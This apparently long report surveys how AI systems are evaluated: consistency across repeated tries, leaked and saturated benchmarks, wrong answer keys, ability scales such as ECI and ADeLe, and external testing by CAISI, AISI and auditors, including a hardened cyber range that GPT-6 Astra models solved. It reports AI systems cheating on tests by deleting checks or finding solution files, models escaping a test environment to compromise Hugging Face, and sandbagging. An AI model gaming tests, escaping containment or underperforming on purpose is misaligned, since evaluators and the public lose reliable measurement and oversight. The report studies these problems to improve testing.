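The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, often coped well with technical faults such as a server timeout, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would get wrong. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old.

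Newer evidence supports the same conclusion for much stronger models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

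The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent on the best-case measure, which gives credit for succeeding at least once. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them reached 92.4 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The widest gap between the best-case and consistent scores was 80 points, for a model that was consistently right on only 18.6 percent of the families. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

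For the first question in each family, Kelly and colleagues selected only questions that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries, and only if the failure looked absurd. These figures therefore do not estimate how often a model fails at easy requests in general. They do show that a model able to answer a question may still fail to do so on some tries, and that a single-try score of 97 percent is little indication of this.

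The Princeton proposal would make testing more expensive, since five runs cost about five times as much as one. The Network's guide, published after the Princeton comment, asks for several trials per item and tells evaluators to choose a way of combining them that reflects the construct. But its three principles for designing a protocol are comparability, resemblance to real use and cost control, so an evaluator could follow the guide and still publish only an average. For a release decision, the extra runs seem worth the money at least where a system will act without anyone checking its work. The Princeton researchers similarly say an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

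### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model's score then partly reflects memory. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because people discuss them on web pages that later become training data.

The usual remedy is to keep the test questions secret. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale built it with NIST's AI centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the company withheld the data because models learn and "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports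 that NIST has also begun to test models on blind data.

Outsiders cannot check questions that are kept secret. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing about a fifth of their questions and keeping the rest private. Readers can then judge what kind of test it is, but they have to trust the organisers about the private questions.

### Outgrown questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so highly that it no longer separates them. Models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* (2026) presents a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions. When the exam appeared in January 2025, the best model scored 8.3 percent. By 12 February 2026, the record was 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and models have improved a great deal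 since.

Harder questions therefore help for only a limited time. Kelly and colleagues instead keep the questions easy and require consistency.

Saturation matters more for some uses of a test than for others. It spoils a ranking, as it did with Glaser's students, but if every medical assistant on the market passes a sound test of recognising emergencies, the test still works as a standard of competence. A saturated test of dangerous knowledge is less useful, because it can no longer show that a new model is safe or how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

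### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmark questions have incorrect official answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84 percent. The reviewers reported the errors to the organisers. All 99 questions were text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam.

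The way the exam's creators selected questions may have made this worse. They showed each submitted question to several AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always survives this filter, because a model that gives the right answer appears to have failed. The filter reduced more than 70,000 submissions to about 13,000. If 3 percent of the submissions had wrong keys and all of these got through, they would have made up 16 percent of the remaining questions. Experts then vetted those questions, which should have removed some errors, but the physics review shows that they missed others.

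Wrong answer keys especially distort measures of reliability. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the key was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks that had been checked, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Checking every key by hand is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. NIST's statistical estimates of question difficulty can narrow the search by helping to pick out suspicious questions, such as one that every strong model gets "wrong".

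### Loopholes in the scoring

A system can also get a high score without doing the task. The Network's examples include looking up the answers online, deleting the checks that a program is failing, and finding a solution file left in the test environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The incident strengthened calls for test environments that give models fewer chances to manipulate or memorise the test data.

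The Network recommends disabling internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the test environment and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating. People should check a sample of the scanners' results. Evaluators can use the same scanners to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. The July attack shows that isolation can fail against a capable system, so evaluators need the scans even when they believe the environment is sealed.

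When a scan finds that a system cheated on an item, the evaluator must decide how to score it. Counting the item as a success is plainly wrong. Counting it as a failure makes sense for a standard of competence, since a user who asked for working software did not get it. For a standard of danger, though, a failure mark could make a capable system look harmless. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the system was not trying to do the task, so the attempt is no evidence about whether it can, and the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the item again.

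## Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

A well-run benchmark estimates how often a system succeeds on items like those in the test. A health service choosing an AI medical assistant also needs to know how it will do on tasks that no benchmark contains, and an average score is little help there. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition. That score doesn't show how the model's chance of success differs between the easiest problems in the competition and the hardest. To predict success on a particular task, testers need to measure the task's difficulty and the system's ability on the same scale.

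### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured in the same units, and when they are equal, P is 50 percent. The number a is the item's slope. If a = 1, a system with an ability of 3 has a 73 percent chance of success on an item of difficulty 2 and a 27 percent chance on an item of difficulty 4. If a = 2, those chances become 88 and 12 percent. A steep item therefore separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below it, but it is little help in measuring anyone much stronger or weaker. Some versions of the model add a third parameter for lucky guesses, because random guessing gets a quarter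 of four-option questions right.

A system with an ability of 4 fails half the time on tasks of difficulty 4, so it cannot be relied on at that level. With a slope of 1, its ability must exceed the difficulty by 2.9 for a 95 percent chance of success, and by 4.6 for 99 percent. Anyone who sets a required ability in a capability standard has to allow for this margin.

P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so testers have to fix the zero and the unit of the scale in some other way. They also have to estimate each item's difficulty, from how many systems fail it or by reading it and judging what it requires.

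### Inferring difficulty from results

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, infers the difficulty of benchmarks from models' scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats each benchmark as one large item. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A program then adjusted estimates of each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the formula reproduced the scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they did take.

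Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The current method also gives each model a 90 percent interval.

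The index is useful for following progress over years, because a new benchmark can take over when an old one is saturated. There is also some outside evidence that it measures something real. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it too often. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of this "time horizon" on about 60 percent of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The correlation was high (R² = 0.85).

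The main simplification is using one number for everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. That could easily happen to a medical assistant. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but a health service would need one for medicine.

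Other weaknesses come from using whole benchmarks. Results on individual questions are often unavailable, so the index does not distinguish easy questions from hard ones within a benchmark. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count almost twice as much, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model was still failing them.

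The larger problem for a capability standard is that the scale depends on the whole collection of models and benchmarks. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns in its FAQ that a value means nothing by itself. A model's value may also shift slightly when results for other models arrive. If a regulator set a threshold at 160, a model near it could cross it without being retested. A task that no system has attempted has no difficulty rating on this scale, so the index cannot predict which systems will succeed at it.

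### Rating difficulty from the item

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates the item itself by how much of each ability it requires. The general idea is much older. The linear logistic test model, which Fischer proposed in 1973, also calculates an item's difficulty from its features, but it gives each test-taker a score for only one ability, and its parameters can change when the population of test-takers does. ADeLe scores a system on 18 abilities, using only that system's results.

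Each of the 18 rubrics describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, so it helps to detect memorised answers. Volume is how long the item takes. For example, ten simple sums marked as one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong.

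The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve an item at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Not all of the paper's examples fit this rule. The paper suggests that the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away, may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most children pass it by about the age of five. Romero and colleagues kept the ADeLe rubrics for their worldwide scales but replaced the rule of thumb with estimates of how many people could answer each item.

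Zhou and colleagues built their battery from 20 recent benchmarks comprising 63 tasks. They started with 21,996 items and removed any that appeared ambiguous, subjective or paired with a wrong answer, or that two AI graders disagreed on. That left 16,108. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used step-by-step reasoning to assign each item a level on each rubric, producing 289,944 ratings. For example, one item about a 58-year-old man got level 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

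After a system has answered all the items, the testers plot its success rate against the demand level for each ability. Most items require several abilities, so a system might fail a physics question because of the algebra. To reduce the effect of other abilities, the plot for a given ability includes only items on which no other demand is higher. The testers then fit a falling logistic curve, called a characteristic curve, to the points. The system's ability is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

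For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 items met this condition for knowledge of natural science. The model got 62 percent of them right, and its ability was 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the model's average score would fall below 40 percent. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

A model's results on the 18 abilities form its ability profile. Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is uncertain because it is based on only about 300 items.

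### Predicting success on a new task

Zhou and colleagues give a small example with four abilities. A system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the first, third and fourth demands by 1, 3 and 2 levels but falls two levels short of the second, so they predict that it will fail. Because the profile shows where the shortfall is, a tester can see that either improving the second ability or making the task less demanding in that respect could help. Comparing averages would have misled the tester, because the system's abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25.

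Turning the four gaps into one probability is harder. With a slope of 1, the logistic formula gives separate chances of success of 73, 12, 95 and 88 percent. If overall success required all four, and they were independent, its chance would be their product, about 7 percent. But the paper's simple formulas use various kinds of average. The geometric mean of the four chances is 52 percent and the ordinary mean is 67 percent, and neither looks like a prediction of failure.

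The main predictor, which Zhou and colleagues call an assessor, therefore learns from data how the demands combine. It is a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. For each model, it takes an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. Training one takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two other predictors that work from the wording of the questions: a fine-tuned language model, which took 300 hours on a graphics processor, and a random forest that uses averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings).

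They scored the predictor with AUROC. Given one randomly chosen item that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the correctly answered item the higher probability of success. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure. OpenAI's o1 got 84 percent of the battery right, so a predictor that always forecast success for o1 would be 84 percent accurate without telling any two items apart.

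| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. On familiar tasks the ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model, but they hold up better when a whole benchmark is new, which is the case that matters most before a release. At 0.75, the predictor still ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop from familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks was larger for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

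The predicted probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. On unfamiliar benchmarks, they differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. A health service could therefore trust the method more to estimate the overall failure rate on a new kind of task than to identify which questions a system will get wrong.

Microsoft's article on the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are for familiar tasks, and they are AUROCs rather than accuracies (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B).

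The last row of the table is awkward for benchmark designers because it shows that three numbers, for how unusual, how long and how guessable an item is, predict a good deal of a model's success without any rating of reasoning or knowledge. This may be partly because unusual and long items also tend to require more ability. Leaving out the three numbers lowers AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the other ratings contain most of the same information.

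Rating an item requires only its text, so it can be done before anyone knows the right answer or any system has attempted the item. A health service that already had an assistant's results on the battery could have a language model rate a month of patients' messages, then use the ratings to estimate how many the assistant would handle badly, before paying doctors to write reference answers. But the battery leaves out tasks that call for long answers or have several valid ones, so the published results do not show whether this method works for advice to patients.

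### What existing benchmarks test

The same ratings can show what a benchmark measures. A good test of logical reasoning should include items that require many different levels of it, and few items that are hard for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues call the first property sensitivity and the second specificity. Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or the other.

A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a low score might reflect poor comprehension or missing knowledge. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot show how far a system's ability extends. Hardly any of the benchmarks required more than a low level of spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

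Messick described these two faults in human tests, which can leave out part of what they are meant to measure or let something else affect the score. Test designers used to need experts to find such faults, but demand ratings can give a first indication within hours. The ratings may also explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on another, simply because the second demands more.

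The ratings don't prove that there are 18 separate abilities. Learning and abstraction was so closely correlated with two other demands that very few items could separate them. An assessor given only six of the 19 inputs had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, almost as good as the assessor given all 19. A much shorter list would probably be enough for prediction, but the longer list is more useful for understanding why a system fails.

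### How far to trust the raters

Everything in ADeLe depends on the ratings. Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of 900 items, 50 for each rubric, with three people rating each item. The raters worked separately at first, then met to settle large differences. Their agreement before the meeting averaged 0.83 on r_WG, an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement between GPT-4o and the settled human ratings averaged 0.86.

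This is the kind of check the OECD's levels still lack, and the results are encouraging. But all five raters co-wrote the paper, and outsiders working only from the rubrics may agree less. Agreement also varied between rubrics. GPT-4o's lowest figure, 0.75, was for applied science, the rubric that covers medicine, and the human raters reached only 0.73 among themselves on it. Some of them said they had rated items beyond their expertise, and others could not explain their ratings afterwards.

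Research on other rating tasks also suggests caution. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Median agreement was 0.91 when a model repeated the task with the same instructions, but 0.76 across different, equally defensible versions of the task. Consistent ratings from GPT-4o therefore don't show that another prompt would have produced the same levels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts, and found that models agreed less with people where people agreed less with each other. Neither study tested ADeLe, and judging the tone of a tweet may be more subjective than judging the difficulty of a physics problem. Still, a standard that uses such ratings should name the rating model and the prompt, and test whether a second model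 changes any verdict.

GPT-4o rated the items, helped grade the answers and was the most predictable of the 15 models tested. This is probably not mainly because its ratings reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, since Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable and neither rated nor graded anything.

The best evidence for the ratings is that they predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks. They could not have done so if they were as poor a guide to what is hard for AI systems as the question writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond. This supports using the ratings for language models like those in the study. Whether the same holds for much stronger systems is less certain.

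### Newer models and later versions

All 15 models in the 2025 preprint are now far behind the best. The most accurate was the December 2024 version of o1. Like the other strong reasoning models, it still succeeded fairly often at level 5, and there were too few items hard enough to find their limits. When a system's success rate has not dropped to 50 percent within the tested levels, its estimated ability depends partly on how the testers extend the curve. Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and gave that point half the total weight in the fit. For a current model, an estimated ability of 6 or 7 would largely reflect this assumption.

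They propose a second set of rubrics that would spread items now rated 5+ over levels 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below level 5 would stay the same, so a standard written today would not need rewriting. This would be an advantage over the ECI, but someone still has to find very hard items with correct answers.

The battery is also limited to text. Its rubrics don't cover navigation, robotics or images, and few of its items require a system to interact with anyone or adapt over several steps. An assistant that searches patient records and books appointments has to do both.

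The research appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and Microsoft's article on it mentions results for GPT-5. In May 2026 the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still described the first version of the battery and invited other researchers to add levels, abilities and benchmarks. Among papers by other researchers, *Scales++* (2025) uses the rubrics to choose small sets of items that make testing cheaper, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities.

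Publishing the rubrics could make sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, harder to detect. This risk matters especially for standards of danger. Sandbagging is easiest to spot when the failures make no sense, such as when a model misses easy items but solves hard ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could use the rubrics to choose which items its model should fail, producing a believable profile of a weaker system. An evaluator who sees only the developer's results would have little chance of noticing.

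## Assessments built and run by outside evaluators

A developer can arrive at a flattering result without deliberately deceiving anyone, through many small choices that each seem reasonable. Its staff write test items about the risks they have already thought of, stop adjusting the prompts once the score looks right, and publish the results that support the launch. They may not notice that all of these choices favor the company.

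An outside assessment takes some of these choices away from the developer. Outsiders can write the items, run the test, or interpret and publish the results. An announcement may call an assessment "independent" when outsiders did only one of these jobs, though having outsiders do each job guards against a different problem.

### What independence guards against

When outside evaluators write the test items and keep them secret, the developer cannot train its model on them or leave out the topics on which the model does badly. Outsiders may also know things the developer's engineers do not. An ambulance dispatcher has heard how people describe a stroke while it is happening, and would probably write more realistic items for a medical assistant than a software team would. But good items give little protection if the developer runs the test twenty times on its own machines and reports the best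 score.

When outsiders run the test, they choose the prompts, tools and computing budget, decide how many attempts to count, and read the transcripts. This control matters most for standards that measure danger, because weak elicitation makes a product look safe. Transcripts also contain evidence that scores leave out. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, according to its list of publications.

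When outside evaluators interpret and publish the results, the developer cannot withhold a bad result, delay it until after launch, or describe a mediocre score as a strong one. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish lacks this kind of independence, even if its own staff wrote and ran every test item.

### Government testers

In the United States, a centre within NIST tests the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026, and NIST used the new name on its November draft about uplift. The centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft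 and xAI in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide a capability. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments and after a model's release.

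The centre is independent of the developers but not of the government, which has its own interests. The Commerce Department has made the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing, and one purpose of the agreements is to inform the government about international competition in AI. The centre therefore both assists and examines American developers. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, after problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. If the centre's findings became politically awkward, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened them, particularly where the testing was classified.

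The UK institute, AISI, says it dates from 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body and says the institute helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

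AISI depends on developers' cooperation to test closed models, and it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In 2026, it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a blind-test programme under its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. According to PYMNTS, researchers and other experts can contribute data and tasks, and in return NIST tests leading models on them and tells the contributors how the models compare. Developers can also submit models. The data stay in a sealed environment that developers cannot enter, and NIST applies the same metrics and scoring to every model.

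This arrangement separates the people who write the items from the people who run them, and both from the developer. Participation is voluntary, and the programme is still small. According to NIST, which plans to add more tasks, the first three all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A health service could not yet use the programme to test how an assistant handles patients' written messages, but this would be a good task for a hospital to contribute, because hospitals have realistic messages that no developer has seen.

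### External evaluators in codes and laws

Signing the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and keep confidential information secure. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time.

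A developer is exempt from using external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

There are good reasons for both exemptions. Testing a minor update from scratch would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a company cannot hire qualified experts if none exist. But the developer initially judges whether an exemption applies. When it claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, it relies partly on its own benchmark results, which an outside evaluator would want to check.

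Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An audit usually checks whether a company has followed stated rules and kept proper records, while an evaluation measures what a model can do. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without checking whether those tests were any good. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

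The White House accord has a much earlier deadline. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Under the accord, an independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance.

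TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reports that the accord's commitments are voluntary. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. Their contracts with the auditors will largely determine whether the auditors run their own tests and whether the public sees the results.

### A hardened network, tested in full

AISI did all three jobs itself in an assessment it published on 1 December 2026. The assessment tested whether an AI system could take control of a well-defended company network without human help. It used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks and defence.

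In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range, The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported at the time that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas and many of the protections security specialists recommend. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model had one objective, to gain administrative control of the research area, and started without login credentials.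 AISI disconnected the range from the internet and switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike earlier ranges, had no planted weakness. This makes the test more realistic but failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

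Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the model's true success rate on this network is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

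Two models released in 2026 solved the range the first time AISI tested them. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

According to AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no credentials. In effect, they started inside the outer defences. The results therefore measure what the models can do from inside a network, not how often they could have got in from outside. The next version will test both starting positions separately.

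Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

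The models may have done worse because nobody guided them during the runs, and AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. It says the test shows only the models' minimum capabilities. That is fair for the task they performed, but the test doesn't establish a minimum for the whole job of breaking in from outside, because the setup error let them skip part of it.

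Even with these limits, the assessment is good evidence of a large advance. AISI said it supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a rating OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra at launch. The NCSC was more cautious about what the results mean for real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

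### Too little time

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and AISI published its results around two weeks after that. Four days were enough because the runs were short and all succeeded.

Four days of access would have been much less useful if the model had failed. The evaluators would have needed to try other prompts, inspect the transcripts and repeat runs with more computing power before concluding anything. AISI has shown elsewhere that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator working one run at a time could finish only two in four days. Short access can therefore be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but is rarely enough to rule one out.

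The EU Code requires adequate time for evaluation, although a developer and an evaluator may disagree about what is adequate. Testing can also continue after launch, as the American agreements allow. Later tests can still lead to new safeguards, but people may already have used the capability by then.

### Redacted evidence and secret tests

An evaluator may see evidence that readers never do. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Such a concern can be genuine, and a conclusion from someone who has seen the evidence is worth more than a developer's word. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, but a second evaluator with access to the full version could, and could state publicly whether the redacted material supports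 the conclusion.

Secret tests raise a similar problem, since outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys or for setup errors like the one in Zero Energy. The Zero Energy error became public only because AISI disclosed it. Still, NIST hides its data to prevent contamination, and a government has good reason to keep detailed tests of weapons knowledge classified.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing their methods and software while keeping the items secret. AISI has released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software. Two evaluators can also work together, as the British and American bodies have done. If they run the same test separately and get different results, they know that the difference needs explaining.

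An evaluator who sends confidential test items to a model on the developer's servers may reveal them to the developer, but the developer may not want to hand over its model. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the American centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods succeed, evaluators should have less reason to withhold their items, and developers less reason to withhold their models.

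### Who pays, and who is qualified

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides strong evidence that this matters, from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

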